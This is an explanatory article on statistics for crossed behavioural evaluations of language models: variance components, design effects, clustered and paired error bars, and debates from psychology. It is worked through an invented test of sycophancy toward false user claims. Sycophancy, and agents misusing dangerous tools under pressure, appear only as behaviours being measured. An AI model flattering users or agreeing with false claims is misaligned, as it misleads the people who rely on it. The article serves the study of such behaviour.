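# Statistical design for behavioural evaluations that cross prompts, personas and language models

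## What is a crossed behavioural evaluation?

A behavioural evaluation, also called a propensity evaluation, measures how often a language model acts in a particular way, such as flattering the user or agreeing with a false statement. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, such as stereotyping, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A capability test measures whether the model can do a task at all. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents misuse dangerous tools under pressure, distinguishes what language models "can" do from what they "would" do. It found that the two were largely unconnected and that more capable models were not inherently safer.

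A propensity can be too strong or too weak, whereas more capability never lowers a score. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option has the highest expected value, at 15 dollars, so a system does badly if it is too cautious and takes the certain 10 dollars, or too reckless and takes the 1% chance. Agreement with users can also be too strong or too weak. A language model that endorses every claim is sycophantic, and one that contradicts every claim is not useful either, but the second model would get a perfect score on an evaluation that contains only false claims.

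The prompt also has a different role than in a capability test, where the evaluator may reword it until the language model does its best, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes, gives this advice. A rate of agreement has no best prompt. It depends on what the user claims and who the user appears to be, so the evaluator needs many claims and many users. Evaluators usually combine every claim with every user and give all the combinations to every language model, a design called a crossed evaluation.

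### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often language models agree with a user's mistaken claim. The evaluator writes 40 items. In each one, a user asserts something false, for instance that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and asks for the language model's view. The evaluator also writes 10 personas, short descriptions of the user such as "a retired chemistry teacher" or "a nervous first-year student", and puts each persona in front of each item, which makes 400 prompts. Five language models each answer every prompt five times, in a fresh conversation each time. The five answers a language model gives to the same prompt are called repeats.

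The count is 40 items × 10 personas × 5 language models × 5 repeats, or 10,000 responses. The evaluator then runs everything again with a sentence added to each prompt that tells the language model to correct factual errors. The presence or absence of this instruction is the condition, and the two conditions together give 20,000 responses. A grader marks each response 1 if it agrees with the false claim and 0 if it does not. A few rows of the resulting table might look like this:

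| Row | Item | Persona | Language model | Repeat | Instruction to correct | Agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 (Sydney) | 1 (teacher) | A | 1 | absent | 1 |
| 2 | 1 (Sydney) | 1 (teacher) | A | 2 | absent | 1 |
| 3 | 1 (Sydney) | 1 (teacher) | A | 3 | absent | 0 |
| 6 | 1 (Sydney) | 1 (teacher) | B | 1 | absent | 0 |
| 26 | 1 (Sydney) | 2 (student) | A | 1 | absent | 1 |
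| 251 | 2 (another claim) | 1 (teacher) | A | 1 | absent | 0 |
| 10,001 | 1 (Sydney) | 1 (teacher) | A | 1 | present | 0 |

Real evaluations of this kind can be far larger. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small language models 4,950 prompts under each of 275 personas, which comes to 1,361,250 pairs of persona and prompt for each language model. Their personas described the character the language model had to play, not the user. They made the language models choose the most likely next word every time, so repeats would have added almost nothing. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) is closer to the invented example because its personas describe users. It drew them from a pool of 500 and tested nine language models.

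*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that persona prompts can conflate sycophancy with personalization. For example, a language model that gives a chemist a more technical answer than it gives a child is personalizing its answer, not being sycophantic. Items with a plainly false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, avoid most of this problem because the correct answer is the same for every user.

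### Crossed and nested factors

A factor is any feature of the design that comes in several versions, or levels. The item factor has 40 levels and the persona factor has 10. Two factors are crossed when every level of one is paired with every level of the other. Items, personas, language models and conditions are all crossed in the example. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, borrow from psychology the definition of a fully crossed design as one in which "every respondent responds to every situation".

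A factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of reading-comprehension tests, where several questions concern one passage and make no sense with any other. Repeats are also nested. The third repeat in row 3 has no particular connection to the third repeat anywhere else in the table, because the number is only a count. Wordings can be nested or crossed. If the evaluator phrased the Sydney claim in three ways, those phrasings would be nested in that item, but a stock ending such as "Don't you agree?" that the evaluator could attach to all 40 items would be crossed with them.

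Crossing makes comparisons fair. If each language model had its own two personas, a gap between language models A and B might come from the personas rather than the models. The drawback is that many responses share material. Within one condition, each item appears in 250 responses, each persona in 1,000 and each language model in 2,000. Any one response has the same item, persona or language model as 2,979 of the other 9,999.

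### Why responses resemble each other

Two responses to the same item tend to agree because some false claims are more convincing than others. A widespread misconception may be accepted by most language models under most personas, and an absurd claim by none. Two responses from the same language model also tend to be alike because the model's training affects how readily it contradicts people. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, the rate of sycophancy without any persona ranged from 12% in one language model to 100% in another, though these figures are rough because the grader matched keywords. Personas matter too, but their effect varies between language models. Agreeable personas were associated with more sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B (correlation 0.87) and less in GPT-OSS 20B (correlation −0.48). Some of the resemblance between responses therefore comes from the combination of persona and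 language model, not from either factor alone.

A variance component is the part of the variation in responses due to one factor or one such combination. Kriegmair and Wulff estimated several of them in a design much like the example's. Ten language models rated over 100,000 words, five times each, on 14 scales such as morality and concreteness. The statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

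rating = overall mean + word + language model + (word × language model) + residual

The "word" term captures what all ten language models' ratings of a word have in common, and the "language model" term captures each model's general tendency to rate high or low. The combined term captures how far a model's rating of a particular word departs from what those two terms predict. The residual is the variation that remains between repeats. Averaged over the scales, words accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the combination of word and language model for 16.9%. The combination's share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. These are ratings of single words, so the percentages may not carry over to sycophancy. But they show that language models can differ on individual items as well as in their general level, and an evaluator who compares only averages will miss the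 item-level differences.

The components can also differ greatly in size. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) crossed 1,000 complaints with 36 personas, two sets of rewritten texts and six orders of the answer options. Persona effects that held across both sets of rewrites accounted for about 1.6% of the variance in responses to the same complaint, while the choice of language model for the rewriting accounted for 47.1%. The invented example has only one wording per item, so an effect like this would be mistaken for a difference between items. The complaint study could not separate the four-way interaction of its factors from random noise, because that requires repeated responses and it collected only one per combination.

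### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation for a single factor in a crossed design is that factor's variance component divided by the sum of all the components. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses this ratio to compare subject domains, objects and random seeds. It is also the expected correlation between two responses that share only that factor. If two responses share several factors, the numerator is the sum of the components for those factors and their interactions.

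For example, suppose that in one condition items account for 20% of the variance in agreement, language models for 10%, personas for 2%, and the combination of item and language model for 10%. The combination of item and persona accounts for 1%, as does the combination of persona and language model, and the three-way combination accounts for 2%. The remaining 54% is variation between repeats.

| What two responses have in common | Sum of shared components | Expected correlation |
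| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Persona only | 2% | 0.02 |
| Language model only | 10% | 0.10 |
| Item only | 20% | 0.20 |
| Item and language model | 20% + 10% + 10% | 0.40 |
| Item, persona and language model | everything except repeats | 0.46 |

Many papers on personas use a simpler version with two components, between personas and within them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) computes it separately for each question. A value of 1 means that a persona gets the same response on every call, and 0 means that personas differ no more than repeated calls for the same persona do. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which took three samples of text per persona, reports averages from 0.505 for the language model Qwen3-4B down to 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her, for which more than 80% of the variation in writing style was noise.

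The two versions can give quite different numbers for the same data. With the invented figures, the crossed intraclass correlation for personas is 0.02. If an analyst looks at one item and one language model at a time, differences between personas account for 6% of the original variance (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) and differences between repeats account for 54%, so the intraclass correlation is 6/60, or 0.10. Both values are correct, but an intraclass correlation is hard to interpret unless its author states what the denominator includes.

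### In what sense repeats are independent

The five repeats are independent observations in one sense. A given prompt and language model have some probability of producing agreement, and each fresh conversation is a new draw with that probability. Someone who already knew the probability would learn nothing about the second answer from seeing the first.

The evaluator does not know a prompt's chance of producing agreement, though, and that chance differs from one prompt to the next. Suppose that half of the prompts have a 90% chance of producing agreement and the other half a 10% chance. The chance of agreement on a prompt picked at random is then 50%. After one response that agrees, the prompt is probably from the 90% group, and the chance that the next repeat also agrees rises to 82%. Repeats are therefore strongly related when the prompt's chance is unknown, even though they are independent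 given the prompt and the language model. Miller makes the same point about benchmark questions, where pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives an inconsistent standard error. This mistake can make an evaluation look much more precise than it is. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication, a term from biology.

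Even conditional independence requires the language model to stay the same throughout the run. Lin warns that some providers update their systems silently. An update halfway through the run would make repeats from the same week resemble each other for a reason not recorded in the table. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also notes that outputs vary with how the provider batches requests, so repeats are not quite identical even at a sampling temperature of zero, which in principle removes the randomness.

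Repeating a prompt, however many times, also cannot show whether the score depends on the prompt's wording. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, separates test–retest reliability, the stability of a score when the same test runs again, from parallel-forms reliability, its stability across wordings that mean the same thing. Lin cites an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' apparent moral preferences.

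### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed when the conclusion concerns only the levels tested, and random when those levels stand for a wider population. The condition in the example is fixed because the evaluator cares only about this instruction, present or absent. The items are naturally random, since nobody has a special interest in these 40 false claims. Miller likewise treats benchmark questions as draws from a large unseen population. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) handles prompts this way in its regressions, giving each prompt a random intercept (its own baseline rate) because the same prompts recur across conditions and runs. Personas and language models can be fixed or random, depending on what the evaluator wants to claim.

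### Where official guidance stands

Official bodies have so far written mostly about capability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers only automated benchmarks, and guidelines for other types of evaluation should follow. NIST's newest draft, announced on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

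The International Network's guide builds on AI 800-2. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first. The guide recommends running several trials per item and reporting some measure of uncertainty with every result, which is sound advice for behavioural evaluations too. But it excludes propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results, and says only that future publications may cover such areas. The nearest thing to official statistical advice on crossed data is another NIST report, AI 800-3 (February 2026), which fits mixed-effects regressions to the results of 22 language models, but all three of its benchmarks test capability.

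## How far off are error bars that ignore the crossing?

The simplest error bar for a rate treats every response as an independent observation. Suppose that, without the instruction to correct errors, 20% of the 10,000 responses in the invented evaluation agree with the user. Scores of 0 or 1 that average 0.2 have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The naive standard error is the square root of 0.16/10,000, which is 0.004. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the evaluator would report a rate between 19.2% and 20.8%.

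A standard error should describe how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the study. If another evaluator wrote 40 new items and 10 new personas and chose five other language models, the rate might easily be 15% or 25%. The naive interval does not account for this variation.

### The variance of a mean in a crossed design

The right standard error follows from writing each response as a sum:

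response = overall rate + item + persona + language model + (item × language model) + (item × persona) + (persona × language model) + repeat

Each term after the overall rate is a deviation that averages zero over its population. If the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the mean is the sum of what each term contributes. Take the item term. An item adds the same amount to all 250 of its responses, and 250 copies of one number average to that number. The mean therefore contains an average of only 40 independent item values, and the item component has a divisor of 40. The item × language model term takes 200 different values (40 × 5), so its divisor is 200. Only the repeat term takes a new value in every row. With I items, P personas, L language models and R repeats, and V for a variance component:

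variance of the mean = V(item)/I + V(persona)/P + V(language model)/L + V(item × language model)/(I × L) + V(item × persona)/(I × P) + V(persona × language model)/(P × L) + V(repeats)/(I × P × L × R)

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula of this kind that also covers prompt wordings and sampling temperature. Here is the calculation for the invented evaluation, with a new set of components that add up to 0.16:

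| Component | Variance | Divisor | Contribution to the variance of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item | 0.020 | 40 | 0.000500 |
| Persona | 0.004 | 10 | 0.000400 |
| Language model | 0.006 | 5 | 0.001200 |
| Item × language model | 0.010 | 200 | 0.000050 |
| Item × persona | 0.002 | 400 | 0.000005 |
| Persona × language model | 0.002 | 50 | 0.000040 |
| Repeats | 0.116 | 10,000 | 0.000012 |
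| Total | 0.160 | | 0.002207 |

(The three-way combination of item, persona and language model is zero here to keep the arithmetic short. Its divisor would be 2,000.)

The standard error is the square root of 0.002207, or 0.047, which is almost twelve times the naive standard error, and the 95% interval now runs from about 11% to 29%. Variation between repeats accounts for 72.5% of the variance of a single response but only 0.5% of the variance of the mean. Differences between language models account for 54% of the variance of the mean, though less than 4% of the variance of a single response, because there are only five models.

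Even 0.047 is less certain than it looks, because a real evaluator has to estimate the components from the same data, and five language models give little information about how much language models vary. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated ratings from three language models and estimated the component for differences between them at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

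### Error bars that shrink too fast

Suppose the evaluator now collects 50 repeats instead of five, for 100,000 responses. The naive standard error falls from 0.0040 to 0.0013, but the crossed standard error falls only from 0.0470 to 0.0469. The naive error bar was about 12 times too short with five repeats, and it is 37 times too short with 50.

Messing found a similar pattern with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The experiment replaced the voters with language-model graders. A naive 95% interval based on one grader and one prompt wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the target value only 78% of the time. The interval had narrowed around the average for that grader and wording, which differed from the average over all graders and wordings. In applications to safety and political ideology, naive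 standard errors were 53 to 70% too small.

Some published error bars reflect only the variation between repeats. In the invented evaluation, a complete rerun with one response per prompt from each language model would usually reproduce the previous rate to within about two percentage points. But the rerun would use the same items, personas and language models, so this agreement doesn't show how much the rate would change with different ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes an extreme case in which two language models never change their answers between runs and get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Rerunning them on the same questions would give the same scores, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because each count has a standard deviation of about 5.

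This affects real rankings. According to Messing, the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. OpenAI also based its intervals for GPT-5 on resampled attempts, and acknowledged in the system card that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

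### The design effect and the effective sample size

When responses fall into separate groups, there is a shortcut. The design effect is the factor by which the grouping multiplies the variance of the mean:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The 1 comes from a response's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 responses in its group. The effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent responses that would give the same precision.

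For example, language model A playing only the retired chemistry teacher gives 200 responses, with five repeats on each of 40 items. With one language model and one persona, the item component and its two combinations all contribute to the variance between items, which is 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.002, or 0.032. Repeats add 0.116, for a total of 0.148. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.032/0.148, or 0.216, and the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.216, or 1.86. The 200 responses are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and accounting for this raises the standard error from 0.027 to 0.037.

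Error bars that ignore grouping are further off when the groups are larger. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to safety benchmarks, which often contain many prompts built from a few templates. With groups of 25 prompts and an intraclass correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size.

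Grouping also makes a perfect result less reassuring. If a language model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance that it passes 520 independent prompts is about 0.5%. If the 520 prompts are instead 52 groups of ten near-copies, and the language model passes or fails each group as a whole, the chance rises to 0.99 to the power of 52, or 59%.

In a crossed design, each response belongs to several overlapping groups, so a single m and a single ρ are not enough. The same logic applies, but the evaluator multiplies each component by the number of responses that share it (250 for the item component), adds the seven products and divides by 10,000. This gives the same 0.0022 as before. The design effect is about 138, so the 10,000 responses estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 73 independent responses would.

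Groups of unequal size reduce the information further. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) uses about 100 million Netflix ratings of 17,770 films, one with 232,944 ratings and another with three. Because the ratings are concentrated on popular films, differences between films add as much variance to the overall average as they would with about 1,800 equally popular films. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows with the same data that resampling individual ratings, a common way of producing error bars, can severely underestimate the variance. Language-model evaluations also become unbalanced when some models refuse to answer or give answers that the grader cannot score.

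### Clustered standard errors

An analyst need not know the intraclass correlation in advance. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which takes the resemblance within groups directly from the scores. For n questions with scores s and mean score s̄, it is:

clustered standard error = √[(naive standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a language model does well on both questions in a pair, or badly on both, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to the naive one. If all the scores in each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

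Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column of the table gives the number of questions divided by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective number of questions |
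| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to far fewer independent questions. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H, and questions about the same passage also appear to be more strongly correlated in DROP. Group size alone is therefore not enough to tell how far off the naive standard error is. Lin recommends reporting both the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation.

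The formula requires the clusters to be independent of one another. That is reasonable for separate passages, but in a crossed evaluation the responses to different items still share personas and language models. The answer then depends on what the analyst takes as the independent unit:

| Independent unit in the analysis | Number of units | Standard error of the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
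| Response | 10,000 | 0.004 |
| Prompt answered by one language model | 2,000 | 0.006 |
| Prompt | 400 | 0.009 |
| Item | 40 | 0.024 |
| Items, personas and language models all sampled | 40, 10 and 5 | 0.047 |

Clustering by item gives error bars only half as wide as they should be. All 40 items share the same personas and language models, so an unusually agreeable set of language models raises every item's average equally and leaves the differences between items unchanged. Multiway clustering accounts for several overlapping groupings at once.

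### The unit of analysis in the Claude 2 test

The choice of unit can change the meaning of a result, as in Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. Kaur reports that Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out harmful prompts and found a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* gave the four cases and the 328 prompts but omitted the five responses per prompt.

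Four of the 328 harmful prompts (1.2%) led to a flagged result, and Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. This is a sound estimate of the rate for harmful prompts of this kind. Dividing the four by the 1,640 responses gives 0.24%, which is meaningless because it divides a count of prompts by a count of responses.

Counting harmful responses would not give 1,640 independent trials either. If the five responses to each prompt always got the same verdict, the design effect would be 5 and the effective sample size 328. According to the model card, the problem appeared in about half of the sampled responses in one of the four cases. A prompt that fails half the time, when nearly all the others seem to fail rarely or never, is a sign of strong clustering. The prompts also represent the wider range of harmful requests, and sampling a sixth response to each would not cover more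 of that range.

The prompt-level rate has a drawback because users receive responses, and the share of those that are harmful can't be calculated from the number of flagged prompts. Kaur argues that developers should state the unit of analysis and publish either the intraclass correlation or the effective sample size. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), the public announcement, reports only that Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test with harmful prompts. Without counts, a reader cannot tell how uncertain that ratio is.

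### Comparisons on the same items

Shared items make an average less precise, but they can make a comparison more precise. If language models A and B answer the same questions, the difficulty of each question affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference. Miller's paired standard error uses the difference dᵢ between the two scores on each question i, with d̄ as the average difference:

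paired standard error = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n]

Without pairing, the standard error of the difference between two scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. Pairing takes into account the correlation r between the scores, which gives √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B). In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly and r is 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

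In the invented evaluation, A and B each give 2,000 responses in one condition. With separate sets of 40 items and 10 personas, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.053. With the same items and personas, the item, persona and item × persona terms cancel. The general difference between A and B is now the quantity to estimate, so the language-model component is no longer a source of error. What remains is:

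variance of the difference = 2 × (0.010/40 + 0.002/10 + 0.116/2,000) = 0.001016

The standard error is therefore 0.032, so a difference of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, compared with about 10 for separate sets. Treating all 4,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of about 0.0125, which is still much too small. Miller's formula, applied to the 40 average differences, one per item, gives 0.025. This is lower than 0.032 because the formula allows for the choice of items but not the choice of personas.

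Repeats matter more in a paired comparison, because the noise between repeats does not cancel. Going from one repeat to five reduces the standard error of the overall rate by 1% and that of the difference between A and B by 17%. The gain can be much greater on real benchmarks. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang considers two language models that each solve about half. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a difference of 11 percentage points. Either pairing or averaging over repeats lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

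Pairing helps only if the two language models tend to do badly on the same prompts or personas. They may not do so for personas. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, agreeable personas pushed two language models in opposite directions. For such a pair, the correlation across personas could be negative, which would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one. The paired standard error would still be the right one to report, because the same personas would be pushing the two rates apart.

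The effect of the instruction to correct errors can also be estimated with a paired comparison, since every item, persona and language model appears both with and without it. Subtracting one condition from the other cancels the general levels of the items, personas and language models. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation between repeats and from how much the instruction's effect varies between items, personas and language models.

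## Which factors should count as samples from a wider population?

The standard error of 0.047 for the invented evaluation assumes that another evaluator would pick new items, new personas and new language models. An evaluator interested only in these five language models would keep the same five, so the appropriate standard error would be smaller. The right error bar depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to. Psychologists have argued over this choice since the 1960s, at first about experiments with words.

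### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In a typical experiment on language, participants respond to a list of words. For a long time, psychologists analysed the participants as a sample of people but the words as if no others existed. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. He illustrated it with a thought experiment from Coleman (1964), which Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell in *Can We Count on LLMs?* Suppose that people type nouns and verbs equally well, averaged over all of English. Experimenter A believes that nouns are easier, tests a group of participants on randomly drawn nouns and verbs, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Experimenter B believes the opposite, draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

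Both can be right about the words they tested. A's nouns may be easier to type than A's verbs, in which case a test with new participants would confirm it. But neither result supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, because a different sample of words could reverse it.

Testing more participants makes the problem worse. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, give a deliberately absurd example. Many laboratories each choose some pictures of landscapes and houses, and measure how fast people press a key when they see a landscape. Each laboratory then tests whether response time depends on the picture's file size being an odd or an even number of bytes. With enough participants, an analysis that ignores the choice of pictures gives almost every laboratory a significant effect, but half find that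 people respond faster to pictures with even file sizes and half find the reverse. This happens because, in each laboratory, one group of pictures is slightly easier to recognize by chance, and with many participants even a small difference becomes statistically significant.

The same thing would happen in the invented evaluation. Suppose the evaluator compares the 20 items whose false claim has an even number of letters with the 20 whose claim has an odd number. The true difference is zero. Both halves use the same personas and language models, so those terms cancel, and the variance of the observed difference is:

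2 × (0.020/20 + 0.010/100 + 0.002/200 + 0.116/5,000) = 0.00227

The standard error is 0.048. An analyst who treats all 10,000 responses as independent would calculate 0.008 and call any difference above 1.6 percentage points significant. A difference that large arises by chance about 74% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 50 repeats instead of five, the false positive rate rises to about 92%.

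### Min-F′ and the case for matched items

Clark's remedy used the F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance. With two conditions and ordinary sample sizes, an F above about 4 is significant at the 5% level. The researcher calculates it twice. F1 comes from each participant's average in each condition, and shows whether the effect is consistent across people. F2 comes from each word's average over participants, and shows whether the effect is consistent across words. Clark then combined them:

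min-F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

If F1 is 6 and F2 is 5, both are significant separately, but min-F′ is 30/11, or about 2.7, which is not significant. Min-F′ is stricter because chance variation from both people and words affects the observed difference, and each separate test leaves out one of those sources.

Simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) support combining F1 and F2 into min-F′. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 could each produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. But min-F′ was very conservative, and so would miss real effects, when words differed little from one another or when the effect differed little between participants. Psycholinguists mostly adopted Clark's argument, and for a time the *Journal of Memory and Language* expected authors to report min-F′. Many researchers, however, showed only that F1 and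 F2 were both significant.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected that the field had misunderstood the problem. F1 goes wrong because the words in one condition may happen to be harder than those in the other. Matching the two sets closely on length, frequency and similar properties removes most of that difference, and using every word in both conditions, with different participants, cancels it. They concluded that F1 is enough in such designs, and that requiring F2 to be significant as well is not justified in any design.

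The objection applies to only some comparisons in the invented evaluation. The effect of the instruction to correct errors is measured with a paired comparison, which protects against differences between items, though an evaluator who generalizes to new items must still allow for the effect varying between them. A comparison between medical and geographical claims would lack this protection because each item belongs to only one subject, just as a word is either a noun or a verb.

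### False positives in social psychology

Outside psycholinguistics, most researchers ignored Clark for decades. In studies of implicit attitudes, for example, participants see photographs of particular Black and white people, who stand for much larger groups. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed how badly the usual analysis can go wrong when it ignores the sampling of such stimuli, the psychologists' word for items. According to Frossard and Renaud, the paper's results show that the false positive rate rises with the number of participants, up to 100%. This rate is calculated for a true effect of zero, so it is not the share of published effects that are false.

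Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed replacing the older F tests with a mixed-effects regression that treats participants and stimuli as crossed random factors. Unlike min-F′, this regression can handle missing responses and additional explanatory variables. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2016), extends the argument to clinical trials. A researcher who compares a new therapy with a standard one may have many patients but few therapists. If the analysis ignores differences between therapists, a few talented ones can make the new therapy look better than it is. An evaluation with thousands of responses from only five language models has much the same problem, because a few unusual models can skew the result.

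### Yarkoni's wider argument

In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Yarkoni argued that stimuli are only one case of a general problem. Psychologists also want their conclusions to hold for other tasks, instructions, experimenters and research sites, but usually analyse their data as if these factors had no effect on the results. Yarkoni counts a factor as random if a replication could use other levels of it and still be the same study.

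In the invented evaluation, the items are again random and the condition is fixed. The language models are fixed if the question is how sycophantic these five are, and random if it is how sycophantic language models are in general. A regression with fixed language models is therefore suitable for the first question, but it is a mistake to use it to make a claim about language models in general.

Yarkoni's main example is a replication of the verbal overshadowing effect, in which people who describe a perpetrator's face become worse at recognizing it. More than 2,000 people took part at 31 sites, and the replication team reported a "robust" effect. But everyone watched the same video of one perpetrator. In the formula for the variance of a mean, the component for videos would be divided by 1, and adding participants or sites could not reduce it.

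One video gives no information about how much videos differ, so Yarkoni assumed values for that variance and recalculated the 95% interval. With a variance of 0.05, the interval included effects in the opposite direction. That is less than the 0.075 Yarkoni estimated for the variance between sites, all of which used the same video. A variance of 0.5, about the size of the residual variance, was meant to cover all the unmeasured factors together. It stretched the interval down to −0.8 and made the estimate practically worthless. The calculation shows how little variation would undermine the general claim, but not that videos really vary this much or that verbal overshadowing is false.

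The invented evaluation has this weakness because its instruction to correct errors has only one wording. Suppose that the instruction's estimated effect has a standard error of 2 percentage points from all other sources, and that its true effect varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. For a claim about such instructions in general, the standard error is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points. Adding items, personas or repeats cannot reduce it below 3 points. The evaluator could test several wordings or limit the claim to the one that the language models saw.

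### Replies to Yarkoni

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Yarkoni's article with 38 commentaries. In one of them, *There is no generalizability crisis*, Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) argued that researchers already have established ways to evaluate generalizability, by trying to falsify or confirm a theory. They objected that Yarkoni's approach requires listing every possible way to measure a psychological concept, which nobody can do.

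Lakens had also argued that scientists mostly deduce predictions from a theory and test them, rather than build general statements from particular observations. Yarkoni disputed this in a blog post, *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* (2020). A significance test on a sample is an inference about something beyond the sample, whatever theory prompted the test.

Another commentary, *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021), accepts that generalization matters but doubts that wider sampling will achieve it. People behave differently once they learn something new, so past observations are a poor guide to future behaviour unless a theory explains what those observations have in common. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) shares Yarkoni's concern but rejects his pessimism, arguing that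 researchers can make progress in small steps and by pooling studies in meta-analyses.

The defence based on deduction is less convincing for behavioural evaluations than for psychology. When an evaluator reports that language models agree with 20% of false claims, the number matters because it is supposed to apply to other claims and other users. The evaluator is usually not testing a theory that predicts 20%. Lakens and colleagues have a stronger point about undefined populations, because there is no list of every mistaken claim a user might make. An evaluator can partly solve this by defining a narrower population, such as false claims in a set of real conversations, and sampling from it. The point about learning also applies, since developers retrain their models. A wide sample of today's models may be a poor guide to next year's unless someone understands why models give in to users.

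### An early application to GPT-4

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to language models in September 2024, when researchers were debating whether GPT-4 could count. Their simplest task was to count how often the word "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches. They generated a new random list for every query and ran 500 queries for each combination of list length and task version, 10,000 in total. The versions differed in ways that would hardly matter to a person. One replaced the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", another made mangoes 70% of the list on average instead of 50%, and another put the list before the question instead of after it.

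| List length | Original version | Airedale and aspidistra | 70% mangoes | List before question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
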